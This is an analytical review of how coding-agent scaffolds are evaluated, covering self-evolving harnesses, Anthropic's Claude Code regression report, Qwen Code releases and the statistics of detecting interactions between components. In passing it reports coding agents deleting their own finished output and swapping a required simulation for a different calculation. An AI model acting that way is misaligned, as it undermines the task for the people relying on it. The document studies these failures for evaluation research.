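Lin and colleagues say that middleware increases the number of turns on hard tasks and that the shell tool's protection of finished work ends some runs too early. Neither effect requires a second component. Redundant checks might still be a problem, because the prediction for 30 tasks could easily be off by four or more. Counting the checks and timeouts in each scaffold would test this more directly than comparing pass rates.

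#### Components that an agent writes during a game

Wang and colleagues found much larger effects on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. Here the agent edited its own scaffold while playing. Its scores, averaged over 25 games, measure its efficiency relative to human players.

| What the agent could edit | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
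| Memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Memory, skills, tools and hooks | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Wang and colleagues say that the last two rows isolate the contribution of skills and tools. Because the ablation is cumulative, the rows do this only for an agent that can also edit its memory. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 11.8 with no editing, 1.5 with memory editing, and 100 when it could edit everything. Memory may have been useful only alongside the new tools, or the tools may have been enough without it. A run with editable tools and fixed memory would help distinguish these two explanations.

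### The agent's predictions about its own edits

The evolving agent predicted which tasks its edits would fix and which they might break. Lin and colleagues compared nine rounds of predictions with the results. Precision is the share of predictions that came true, and recall is the share of actual changes that the agent had predicted.

| Prediction | Precision | Chance | Recall | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
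| Fixes | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Regressions | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

By these figures, the agent predicted fixes about five times as well as chance and regressions about twice as well. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent can explain why an edit should help but can't predict what it will break.

According to the appendix, the agent predicted 43 regressions across the nine rounds, of which 5 occurred. Another 40 regressions occurred that it had not predicted. A developer who reran only the tasks it flagged would therefore have missed 40 of the 45 regressions.

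The chance rates are too low, however, because they assume random guesses among all 89 tasks. Only failed tasks can be fixed, and the agent has information about which tasks failed. The published rates imply about 5.8 fixes and 9.4 fix predictions per round. If about 30 tasks per round had at least one failed run (an estimate from the pass rates), random guesses among those would have a precision of about 19% and a recall of about 31%. The precision and recall of the agent's fix predictions were still higher, but less than twice as high.

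After the same correction, the agent shows almost no ability to predict regressions. It was right 5 times in 43, while random guesses among roughly 65 passing tasks would have been right about 3.3 times. Random guessing would get 5 or more right about a quarter of the time.

Many of these changes may also have been unrelated to the edits. At the variability that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, if an unchanged scaffold ran twice on 89 tasks, about 4 to 14 tasks would fail the first time and pass the second, and as many would do the reverse. AHE's averages of 5.8 fixes and 5 regressions per round fall within that range, though it ran each task twice, which alters the comparison somewhat, depending on how a task that passes once counts. No agent could foresee a regression that happens by chance, and a prediction that an unreliable task will improve often comes true whether or not the edit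 helped. Rerunning the unchanged scaffold would show how often such predictions come true without an edit.

### Several edits judged by one result

Lin and colleagues describe four rounds that set new high scores, each testing a pair of edits to different components. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, warn that developers often see a benchmark score move by a few points without knowing why. A pair of edits makes the change harder to explain, because the loop measures only their joint effect, which combines two separate effects and an interaction. The same total could come from two useful edits, one useful edit and one useless one, or two edits that work only together. With m edits, there are 2ᵐ − 1 separate effects and interactions to estimate from a single difference.

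AHE's task-level predictions are supposed to test each edit separately. For example, the agent might predict that edit A will fix one task and edit B another. The results for those tasks test the edits separately only if the predictions don't overlap, neither edit affects the other's tasks, and tasks don't switch between passing and failing by chance. The case studies show how these conditions can fail.

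#### Two edits with the same predictions

In round 4, the coding agent failed both attempts at an image-rendering task because it produced a correct image, checked it, and then deleted it while cleaning up. The evolving agent responded by adding rules to the prompt for leaving finished work alone and a guard to the shell tool that blocked commands that would delete it.

The agent predicted that each edit would fix the same four tasks. In round 5, three recovered and the fourth improved only partly, so the two edits had identical records. The guard seems to have mattered more on the image task, because in the runs the coding agent still tried to delete the image and the guard stopped it. But a pass rate for the pair can't show this, and the guard alone might not have been enough on the other tasks.

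#### A certain effect with uncertain causes

In another task, the coding agent must fit a statistical model by running a long simulation. It failed all ten attempts in rounds 1 to 5, then passed all ten in rounds 6 to 10. Chance can't plausibly explain this change, so something in the round 6 scaffold must have helped.

Two edits took effect in that round. One extended the guard to protect scripts as well as output files, and the other added middleware that warned about risky behavior. The evolving agent had predicted that the guard edit would fix this task. But after comparing the failed and successful runs, Lin and colleagues credited the middleware with catching most of the coding agent's mistakes, such as replacing the required simulation with a different calculation. AHE's scoring would therefore credit the guard with a success that may have depended mainly on the middleware, or on both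 edits. Just two more runs of this task, one with each edit alone, could have begun to separate their effects.

#### Credit for the prompt

Round 2 added 68 lines to the system prompt and an option to set longer time limits for shell commands, and it reached a new high score. Lin and colleagues describe how the new prompt rules helped the agent recover a damaged database, a task it passed in one of two attempts before the edits and every time afterward. The evolving agent hadn't predicted this fix, so the prompt edit would get no credit for it.

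Yet the final system prompt, most of which probably dates from that round, scored two tasks below the starting scaffold when tested alone. The rules may have helped on the database and hurt elsewhere, or they may have worked only with the longer time limits. The round's overall rise could also have come from the time limits alone, or from chance.

#### Fixes that don't last

The programming task polyglot-rust-c recovered in round 5, after the agent had predicted that the guard and the prompt rules would fix it. Lin and colleagues list it again among the tasks that recovered in round 8 and attribute this recovery to better middleware warnings, so it must have failed in between. A later edit may have broken it, or the agent may pass it only some of the time. In the second case, different edits were credited for passes that were due to chance.

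Edits that build on one another are also hard to judge later. The evolving agent changed the shell tool's code in rounds 2, 5, 6 and 8. The changes in rounds 6 and 8 extend the guard from round 5, so removing that guard would also remove much of what they do. Removing it in a later test would therefore measure the value of the guard with its extensions, which may differ from its value when the agent decided to keep it.

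The evolving agent used some judgment about noisy results. By round 7 the score had fallen from 75.8% to 73.0%, but the agent kept both the guard and the middleware and fixed a weakness in each. The score then rose to 77.0%. Lin and colleagues fairly describe these edits as the agent correcting its earlier decisions. But neither change in the score is clearly larger than the noise, so the rise doesn't show that keeping the two components was right.

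#### Testing each edit separately

In *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) had Claude Code review its finished sessions and propose changes to its scaffold. They then tested 12 of these changes one at a time, running later issues from the same repositories with and without each change. One reason to test such changes is that 18 of the agent's 43 proposals about code-style tools recommended a practice regardless of what had happened in the session.

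This design measures each change in the scaffold used for the test, which AHE's rounds can't do, but it doesn't show how the changes work together. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that two edits can each help the scaffold they were written for and still conflict in a shared one, for example if both change the same retry rule. The system in *Self-Harness* (2026) keeps only edits that pass validation, then merges them. With Qwen3.5, the merged edits raised the pass rate from 18.0% to 36.7%. This gain shows that the edits worked well as a set, but some could have become redundant or harmful after the merge without anyone noticing.

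## Scaffold changes in deployed coding agents that passed their tests

Developers of deployed coding agents merge edits so often that they have little time to test them together. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) counted between 1.5 and 18 releases a week for five open-source scaffolds, compared with 0.8 for the code editor VS Code. They also note that when an agent gets worse after an update, users usually blame the model.

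In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traced the complaints to three changes across Claude Code and two related products. Developers who used the same models directly through the API did not have this problem.

| Change | Start | End | Models |
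|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Prompt line limiting text length | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. Anthropic lowered the default to medium after its tests showed that this made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, but it misjudged how much users would mind the loss in capability. It added notices about the setting, but most users kept the default. The default is now high again, and higher still for Opus 4.7.

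The first two changes overlapped for almost two weeks. The bug remained for three days after Anthropic restored high effort on April 7, so some users would have seen little improvement from the reversal. Anthropic added the prompt line six days after fixing the bug, so the line can't have combined with either earlier change.

### A prompt line that passed weeks of testing

Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor, so Anthropic added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic found no regression in several weeks of internal testing and released the limit with Opus 4.7.

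While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect, this time with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reversed the change. It concluded that the line had hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes".

That phrase describes an interaction. Measuring one requires the line's effect both with and without the other prompt changes, and Anthropic published only part of that evidence. The line-by-line test found a 3% drop on one evaluation, presumably with the other changes in place, as in the prompt that users had. If the line also causes a 3% drop without those changes, it is harmful on its own and there is no interaction. If it causes no drop without them, the interaction accounts for the whole loss.

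The earlier tests found no harm, but they don't establish the line's effect without the other prompt changes. They used a narrower set of evaluations, and Anthropic doesn't say which other changes it means or when it made them. The evaluation that later showed the drop might have shown it from the start. Running that evaluation on the earlier prompt, with and without the line, would distinguish a gap in test coverage from an interaction.

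The line could plausibly do harm by itself. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, and a model can use the text between tool calls to record findings and plan its next step. Limiting that text could hurt performance on hard tasks whatever else is in the prompt, and a test set with few hard tasks would miss the loss. The line could also plausibly have interacted with another edit. For example, if another edit also encouraged brevity, the two together might have cut more text than anyone intended.

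#### The size of the drop

A 3% drop is small enough for a test to miss. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or runs, or say whether the figure is in percentage points. If each prompt were run once and scores varied between runs as much as Bjarnason and colleagues mostly found on SWE-bench Verified, a test at the 5% significance level would detect a true 3-point drop only 22% to 56% of the time. Repeated runs would help, but a finding of no regression means little unless we know how small a regression the test could detect.

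Noise can also produce false alarms, since a team that tests many lines on many evaluations will see some drops of 3% by chance. Chance is less likely here because both models showed the drop. The result also provides no evidence that the line suited Opus 4.7, the model Anthropic wrote it for, any better than Opus 4.6.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a user who claimed that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after the reversal. The user wrote a script to counter five bad habits, including a failure to reread source material, and the output improved. InfoQ takes the improvement as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script countered all five habits at once, so the improvement doesn't show how much the length limit mattered.

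### Two experiments that hid the reasoning bug

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the session history, so the reasons for earlier edits remain available at each step. It also caches the processed history, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. The cache expires after a period of inactivity, and the next request must process the full history again. According to InfoQ, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave the extreme case of a user with 900,000 tokens of history, for whom one such request would use a significant part of the usage limit.

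Anthropic tried to reduce this cost by deleting old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made Claude Code delete it again on every later turn, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn was lost. The model continued to work, but with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach.

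The deletions also caused more cache misses, which Anthropic believes led to seemingly unrelated complaints that usage limits were running out too quickly.

The bug passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and internal use. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and ordinary benchmark runs are never idle that long. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One ran only inside Anthropic and changed how the server queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, and it suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic's staff therefore missed the bug even when they tested the version that outside users had. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

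The display change is an example of masking, in which one change hides the effect of another. Anthropic published no scores for the bug, but suppose it lowers the score in a resumed session by 10 points with the old display and by nothing with the new one, and the new display has no effect of its own. The interaction is then +10 points, which cancels the harm. The faulty code would pass a test that used the new display.

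Masking can also lead developers to blame the wrong change. If Anthropic had ended the display experiment before finding the bug, more sessions would have become forgetful that day. Comparing the versions before and after would have pointed to the old display, which was harmless without the bug.

The experiments hid the bug from testers, and its overlap with the lower effort setting made it harder for outsiders to identify causes. InfoQ cites an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first and that its reasoning had become shallower. Either lower effort or deleted reasoning could produce that pattern. Separating them would require comparing sessions by effort setting and by whether they had been idle for an hour.

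### New procedures and what they can detect

Anthropic announced several changes to its testing:

- More employees will use the exact public version of Claude Code.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, along with continued line-by-line ablations.
- Prompt changes meant for one model will apply only to that model.
- Changes that might make the agent less capable will also get a trial period and a gradual release.
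- The automated code reviewer will see related repositories. In a retrospective test, Opus 4.7 found the reasoning bug when it had them, and Opus 4.6 did not.

The first of these should make internal experiments less likely to mask bugs, although the display change would still have hidden the bug from many testers. Gradual releases may help more, because they expose a change to long and interrupted sessions that no benchmark includes.

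The line-by-line ablations can find a line that hurts in the current prompt, even if it hurts only because of another line. But they don't identify the other line, and like any leave-one-out test, they can miss two lines that do the same harm. The factorial studies of prompt components described earlier avoid both problems by testing combinations, but the number of runs needed grows quickly as the prompt gets longer.

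Mason (2026), in *Imperative Interference*, divided an earlier Claude Code prompt, version 2.1.50, into 56 blocks. Mason then removed 22 of them, one or two at a time, and measured how well Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the instructions. In English, removing any one of these 22 blocks lowered average adherence, in one case by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a Spanish translation, most removals raised it. Mason calls the English instructions cooperative and the Spanish ones competitive, but the direction of a single removal's effect doesn't show whether instructions interact.

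The English drop seems too large to come only from losing the removed block's own instruction. Each block has one test question, so if the average covers all 22 questions, that loss can lower it by at most 0.045. Either removing the block also weakened other instructions, or the full prompt had scored high by chance. Chance is hard to dismiss because all the removals in a language share one baseline. For Haiku, the English baseline was the highest of four languages and the Spanish one was the lowest, so errors in the baselines could produce at least part of the contrast. The experiment ran three trials per question and measured adherence to instructions, not coding quality.

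#### Removing most of the prompt at once

By July 2026 Anthropic had also tried removing lines in bulk. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company cut over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The evaluations may have missed a loss, since the length limit had also shown no regression at first. Unlike single removals, a bulk removal includes every interaction among the deleted lines. But it measures only their total effect, so the effects of useful and harmful lines could have canceled out. Vonk's *Delete your CLAUDE.md every six months* (2026) points out that Anthropic published no ablation table for the cut.

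According to Vonk, Cherny recommends deleting the whole prompt for each new model, using the product, and restoring a line only when the model fails repeatedly in the same way. This procedure resembles an add-one-in test that uses real failures instead of a benchmark. A developer who follows it might never restore two lines that help only as a pair, because neither would fix the failure alone.

Anthropic does not control all the text that interacts with the system prompt, so no test before release can cover every instruction that users will add. When its staff read records of their own sessions, they found requests with instructions both to leave documentation as appropriate and not to add comments. The conflicts arose among the system prompt, skills and the user's request.

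In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu said the team could not be completely confident that a prompt edit had improved the product. The team uses external and internal coding evaluations and is adding tests for behavior that annoys users, such as stopping partway through a job to ask whether to continue. A designated owner must approve every change to the system prompt. Different models now have different prompts, and older models keep the full version. This prevents an edit meant for one model from affecting another, but a result from one prompt may not apply to another.

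#### Fewer switches in Codex

OpenAI's Codex team investigated similar complaints in 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports several small causes and no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, a sampling bug affected under 0.25% of sessions, and accuracy fell when a session compressed its history repeatedly. The team tested every version of the command-line tool from 0.40 onward and two months of prompt changes, and found no regression from the prompts.

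The team also moved all OpenAI employees to the public setup. It removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the system on or off) and planned to remove 80 more. Sixty independent on/off flags allow about 10¹⁸ configurations, too many to test, so removing flags leaves fewer ways for one change to mask another.

### Thirty-five releases with the same model

Neither company published scores for successive versions of its agent, but Ben Sghaier and colleagues produced such scores for Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source coding agent. They tested 35 successive releases, from v0.0.10 to v0.10.3, leaving out one with a known fault that disabled many tools. Every release used the same copy of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct on their own server, so no unannounced model update could affect the results.

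Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran each release twice on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, for 3,500 runs in total. The sample had 20 easy, 25 medium and 5 hard tasks, with a limit of ten minutes per task. They used the same model throughout but kept each release's default sampling parameters, which changed in v0.5.1.

The average pass rate was 30.5%, with no significant trend over time (rank correlation 0.21, p = 0.23). With only 35 releases, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from roughly −0.1 to +0.5, so a moderate upward trend is possible. The time limit could also hide some progress, because later releases took 18% more turns and may have run out of time more often.

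The rise in token use is much clearer (rank correlation 0.74, p < 0.0001). The first nine releases averaged about 391,000 tokens per task, and the latest ones used nearly 668,000. The opening prompt, including tool definitions, grew by about 8%. The two increases interact because the agent resends the prompt at every turn, so the prompt's total token use is its length multiplied by the number of turns.

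#### How much the releases differed

Ben Sghaier and colleagues argue that the differences between releases are real because 87.7% of tasks had the same result in both runs of a release. But the other 12.3% is about 6 of the 50 tasks, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 points for a release's two-run average and about 3.5 points for the difference between two releases.

If all 35 releases were equally good, chance would typically spread their scores over about 10 points. The actual scores ranged from 23% to 39%, so some releases were probably better than others. Identifying which updates made the difference is harder, because the largest gain that Ben Sghaier and colleagues report from a single release is 7 points, or two standard errors, and among 34 transitions one or two would be that large by chance.

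The paper examines several transitions in detail:

| Transition | Pass rate | Tokens per task | Changes it highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0.1.4 to v0.1.5 | 26% to 26% | 217,000 to 330,000 | Search tools; handling of tool output |
| v0.2.3 to v0.3.0 | 26% to 33% | 259,000 to 600,000 | Streaming input and output; support for other languages |
| v0.5.0 to v0.5.1 | 27% to 34% | 561,000 to 642,000 | Sampling defaults; format of tool definitions |

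Some of the paper's figures conflict. Another passage gives the pass rate of v0.5.0 as 32.5%, which would reduce the gain in the last row to 1.5 points. The paper also gives the increase in tokens for v0.1.5 as both 52% and 139%. The figures in the table imply 52%.

#### The kinds of change that went with regressions

Releases with a larger share of new-feature code had higher pass rates (correlation 0.44) but used more tokens (0.40). Releases with a larger share of bug-fix code used more tokens without solving more tasks. Releases with more refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing its purpose, had lower pass rates (−0.37). In comparisons of consecutive releases, larger average code changes and more deleted lines were associated with lower token use.

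These associations with pass rates are fragile. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 22 characteristics of each release, and when they compared changes between consecutive releases, none had a significant association with the change in pass rate. Across the whole period, pass rate correlated most strongly with the ratio of bug reports to feature requests. More bug reports are unlikely to make an agent better, so that correlation probably reflects something else that changed over the same months.

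They also sorted code changes into ten parts of the scaffold. They consider two of these risky: context management, which decides what history the model sees, and the provider layer, which formats requests to the model and interprets its responses. Expanding context management was associated with higher token use. When additions made up a larger share of a release's provider-layer changes, its pass rate tended to be lower than the previous release's, with a correlation of −0.34. Controlling for the total amount of changed code weakens the correlation to −0.22, which is not significant with so few releases.

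To find risky parts, Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested up to 270 correlations in each of two analyses (ten parts, nine measures of change and three outcomes), so about 13 in each would pass the 5% level by chance. Their tables list five for one analysis and six for the other. They say they corrected for multiple tests, but the published p-values match uncorrected ones. They also interpret a negative correlation with effectiveness as harm for the provider layer but as an improvement for the user interface. Both layers may still deserve careful testing because they control what the model reads, but these correlations add little evidence for that.

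#### What the automated checks covered

Qwen Code had more than 300 unit tests, as well as integration and end-to-end tests. These checked whether the software worked, but none measured how many coding tasks the agent solved or limited its token use. Every update in the table passed, including one that more than doubled token use. Ben Sghaier and colleagues suggest that such checks were missing because benchmark runs are costly and developers merged about 20 commits a day.

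Anthropic ran coding evaluations and still missed a regression, so adding a benchmark wouldn't catch every regression. A benchmark would catch large increases in token use more easily than small drops in pass rate. With the two runs of 50 tasks used in this study, a true 3-point drop in pass rate would be less than one standard error.

### One bad change or two that interact

A release usually contains several changes, so a difference between two releases measures the joint effect of those changes, as with AHE's rounds of edits. Version 0.1.5 included six pull requests. Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute its 52% increase in tokens to two of them, one that rewrote the search tools and one that changed how tool output reaches the model. Either alone could have caused the increase, but they could also have interacted, because search results are tool output. If the new tools returned more text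 and the new output code shortened less of it, the two changes together would add more text than the sum of their separate effects.

A longer series of releases doesn't solve this problem. Each release builds on the last, so the series is like a cumulative ablation with several components added at each stage. The 22 release characteristics form 231 pairs, and 34 transitions are far too few to estimate an interaction for each. Those characteristics also describe the development process, such as the share of bug fixes, so even a reliable interaction between two of them wouldn't identify two conflicting parts of the scaffold.

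Bisecting the code history can also mislead. Developers often look for a faulty change by testing a version halfway between a good one and a bad one, then repeating the search in the half that contains the fault. If two changes do harm only together, this method finds only the later one. Reversing that change removes the harm, which seems to confirm that it was at fault, but reversing the earlier change would have worked as well.

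Collecting the missing evidence for v0.1.5 would take fairly few runs. Researchers could build one version without the new search tools, one without the new output code, and one without either, provided the code allows the two to be separated. Testing these three versions and the release itself would give the four scores needed to measure the interaction. At two runs of 50 tasks each, the three extra versions would need 300 runs, compared with the 3,500 in the study.

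## Why testing one component at a time misleads, and what can replace it

Anthropic's length limit passed several weeks of tests, and the result may have been correct for the prompt and evaluations used at the time. A one-component test measures the component's effect with the rest of the scaffold fixed, so if effects aren't additive, a component that passes may no longer pass after the scaffold changes. With ten other on/off components, the test covers only one of the 1,024 possible configurations of those components.

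A component's effect can also change with the model or the task. In Liu's study, adding reflection to the search tool lowered Llama-8B's HotpotQA score by 0.040 over ten seeds. The same addition raised the 70B model's score by 0.072 and the 8B model's accuracy on GSM8K by 11 points. Both gains come from single runs and could be partly due to chance, but a developer who had tested reflection only with the 8B model on HotpotQA would have had no reason to look for them.

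### Two approved revisions that fail together

Suppose the current scaffold solves 70% of tasks and developers propose two revisions, A and B. They approve any revision that doesn't lower the pass rate, and their measurements are exact. The table shows three invented cases. The last three columns give the pass rate of the scaffold the developers end up with.

| Case | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Separate tests, then merge | A first, then B | B first, then A |
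|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 70% | 72% | 73% | 65% | 65% | 72% | 73% |
| Outdated approval | 70% | 73% | 77% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 77% |
| Useful only as a pair | 70% | 69% | 68% | 76% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In the first case, A might shorten the output of each tool while B deletes old output from the history. Either change alone saves space and helps a little, but together they remove information the agent needs. Each revision passes when tested alone against the old scaffold, but the merged scaffold scores 5 points below it. The interaction is 65 − 72 − 73 + 70 = −10 points.

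Testing each revision on top of those already approved would prevent that loss, but then which revision is kept depends on the order of testing. If A is tested first, adding B lowers the score from 72% to 65%, so the developers reject B, although it is the better of the two.

In the second case, testing in sequence keeps both components, because A passes and then B passes on top of it. Once B is in place, A lowers the score by 2 points, but nobody retests A because it has already passed. In the third case, testing in either order misses the best scaffold, because the first revision always fails. WebOperator's tree search may have been a component of this kind.

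### Losses too small to detect

A series of approved revisions can also make an agent worse even if they don't interact. For an agent that solves 70% of 500 tasks, each pass rate has a standard error of 2.0 points, and the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 2.9. A revision that lowers the pass rate by 1 point has a much smaller effect than that, so developers who reject only revisions that score significantly worse at the 5% level will approve it about 95% of the time. They will approve ten such revisions in a row about 58% of the time, and the agent will then solve 60% of tasks.

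Rejecting every revision with a lower measured score would stop about 64% of harmful revisions, but also half of the harmless ones.

This looks the same as a conflict, because in both cases every revision passed and the agent got worse. More runs of each revision against the old version would eventually reveal a 1-point loss, but finding a conflict between two revisions requires testing them together. We can't tell the two explanations apart from the original test results, because the sum of ten measured differences has a standard error of about 9 points and could easily be near zero when the true total is −10.

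Comparing the final scaffold with the original one would reveal either problem. On 500 tasks, a 10-point loss is more than three standard errors, so a single comparison would detect it about 91% of the time.

Developers can also change what counts as passing, because a test that finds no significant loss may have been too small to detect one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method that fixes equivalence bounds in advance, so a change passes only if the data rule out a loss larger than the bound. With a bound of 3 points and a one-sided 5% test, a harmless revision would need about 2,900 runs of each scaffold to have an 80% chance of passing. Developers also need a limit on the total loss, since ten revisions could each lose nearly 3 points and still be within the bound.

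### How many runs an interaction needs

The number of runs needed for 80% power at the 5% significance level is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × c × p(1 − p) / δ²

Here n is the number of runs of each scaffold, p is the pass rate, δ is the true effect, and c is the number of scores that the estimate combines, which is two for a difference and four for an interaction. The table's values are calculated for independent runs with a pass rate of about 70% throughout.

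| Effect to detect | Runs per scaffold | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5-point difference | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| 5-point interaction | 2,600 | 10,500 |
| 2.5-point interaction | 10,500 | 42,200 |

At the $0.70 per issue that Agentless cost, the totals would come to about $1,800, $7,400 and $30,000.

The last total is 16 times the first, the same ratio Andrew Gelman gives in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). An interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect estimated from the same data, which multiplies the required sample by four. Gelman also assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect, which multiplies the required sample by four again. Under those assumptions, a study with 80% power to detect the main effect has only 10% power to detect the interaction. When the interaction reaches significance in such a study, the estimate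 is on average more than three times the true value, so a significant interaction from a small ablation is probably an overestimate.

The factor of 16 depends on the size of the interaction relative to the main effect. In Gelman's 2023 follow-up, it drops to four if the two are equal and to one if the interaction is twice as large. Complete redundancy, as in the earlier example of two components that run the same tests, produces an interaction twice the main effect. The interaction is at least that large whenever one component's effect vanishes or reverses in the presence of another. An experiment large enough to measure the main effect will then also detect the interaction, provided it runs all four scaffolds. Establishing partial overlap takes a much larger experiment.

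### Pairing runs by task

These figures treat the runs as if each scaffold had attempted different tasks. Comparing scaffolds task by task on the same tasks takes fewer runs. Miller gives the number of tasks needed for such a comparison:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K) / δ²

K is the number of times each scaffold attempts each task. σ² is the average variance between attempts at the same task, and ω² measures how much the true difference between the scaffolds varies from task to task.

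The run-to-run variation in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments implies a σ² of roughly 0.05 to 0.16. Suppose it is 0.10 for both scaffolds. If a 5-point gain comes entirely from 5% of tasks changing from certain failure to certain success, ω² is about 0.05. Detecting the gain then takes about 785 tasks with one attempt per scaffold, compared with 1,300 for independent runs. With four attempts, it takes about 315 tasks.

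The same calculation works for an interaction, with four scaffolds and four σ² terms. If the interaction varies between tasks by the same amount, four attempts per scaffold at each of about 470 tasks would be enough to detect a 5-point interaction, and SWE-bench Verified is just large enough. The experiment would need about 7,500 runs, compared with 10,500 without pairing.

More attempts per task reduce σ²/K but leave ω² unchanged. For conclusions that must apply to new tasks, a 500-task study couldn't reliably detect an interaction smaller than about 2.8 points, even with unlimited attempts. If developers care only about those 500 tasks, ω² drops out of the formula, and ten attempts per task with each scaffold would be enough to detect a 2.5-point interaction.

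Lowering the sampling temperature is a poor substitute for repeated attempts. Miller shows that a lower temperature can turn variation between attempts into variation between tasks, which more attempts cannot reduce. In one of Miller's examples, setting the temperature to zero triples the minimum variance that repeated attempts can achieve.

Jarmak reports that one configuration initially led another by 0.054 on five tasks generated from merged pull requests, largely because of a 0.300 lead on one task. After three runs of each configuration, the average lead fell to 0.0035 and the lead on that task disappeared.

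Pairing requires identical tasks, not just tasks with the same names. Jarmak rejected one planned comparison because one arm altered the repository before the agent saw it. Pairing also requires results for each task. With one attempt per task, the usual test is McNemar's, which works like the paired check on Agentless's fix counts.

The analysis itself is not difficult. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons, and every method in it is decades old. Developers who skip such methods tend to overestimate the precision of their results. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Achieving the reported precision would require about three to six times as many runs.

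### Alternatives and their blind spots

The alternatives differ in how many scaffolds they require and in what they can miss.

| Test | Scaffolds for 5 components | Scaffolds for 10 components | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bundle against a trusted version | 2 | 2 | Doesn't identify the cause; gains can hide losses |
| Leave-one-out | 6 | 11 | Redundant components all look useless |
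| Add-one-in and leave-one-out | 12 | 22 | Doesn't show which components interact |
| Removing each component and each pair | 16 | 56 | Can miss redundancy among three or more |
| Fractional factorial for pairwise effects | 16 | 128 | Mixes pairwise effects with larger interactions |
| Full factorial | 32 | 1,024 | Number of scaffolds |

Testing the whole bundle shows whether users will get a worse agent, which is what matters most before a release. The test includes every interaction among the revisions, even unsuspected ones. But the trusted version used as the baseline has to stay the same for several releases. If each new release becomes the next baseline, a 1-point loss per release can accumulate just as it did with single revisions.

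#### Adding and removing the same component

If effects are additive, a component should add as much to the minimal scaffold as to the full one. In the Lean agent, search added 13.3 points to the bare model but only 1.8 to an agent that already had the other two tools. The gap of −11.5 points is the sum of all the interactions that involve search. From this sum, we can tell that search overlaps with another tool, but not whether that tool is the translator or compiler feedback. Two interactions of opposite sign could also cancel and leave no gap.

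With three components, the two kinds of test together already run all eight combinations, so a study may as well estimate every interaction. The two tests need fewer scaffolds than testing every combination only when there are at least four components. With four, they need ten instead of 16.

#### Removing groups

If two components might do the same job, developers can test removing both with just one extra scaffold. This would have prevented the earlier mistake with Fan and colleagues' compression methods, where removing either method looked safe but removing both lowered the score by 49.2 points. But developers have to know which components to group, and similar names are a poor guide. For example, search and compiler feedback look different, but both catch invented names in code.

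Removing each pair of components in turn avoids the guesswork. For five components, this means testing 16 scaffolds: the full one, five with one component missing, and ten with two missing. This method would still miss the overlap among three checks that all catch the same mistakes, since removing any two leaves one in place.

#### Running every combination

A full factorial design appears to require a lot of testing because each new component doubles the number of scaffolds. *Why are we not evaluating multiple competing hypotheses in ecology and evolution?* calls this practical barrier the "fallacy of factorial design", meaning that the method is easy to understand and clearly effective but often impossible to carry out.

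A factorial design tests many scaffolds but needs relatively few runs of each, because every run contributes to every estimate. Half of all runs include any given component and half don't. At a 70% pass rate, about 2,600 runs in total can detect a 5-point main effect for every component. Leave-one-out tests of five components would need about 7,900 runs to do the same, since each comparison uses only two of the six scaffolds. Detecting a 5-point interaction between any pair takes about 10,500 runs in the factorial design.

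Clinical researchers use factorial designs for the same reason. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes IMPROVE-2, a study that tested seven components of therapy for depression. Its design required 632 participants to detect a small effect of any component. Seven separate trials of that size would have needed about 4,400 in total.

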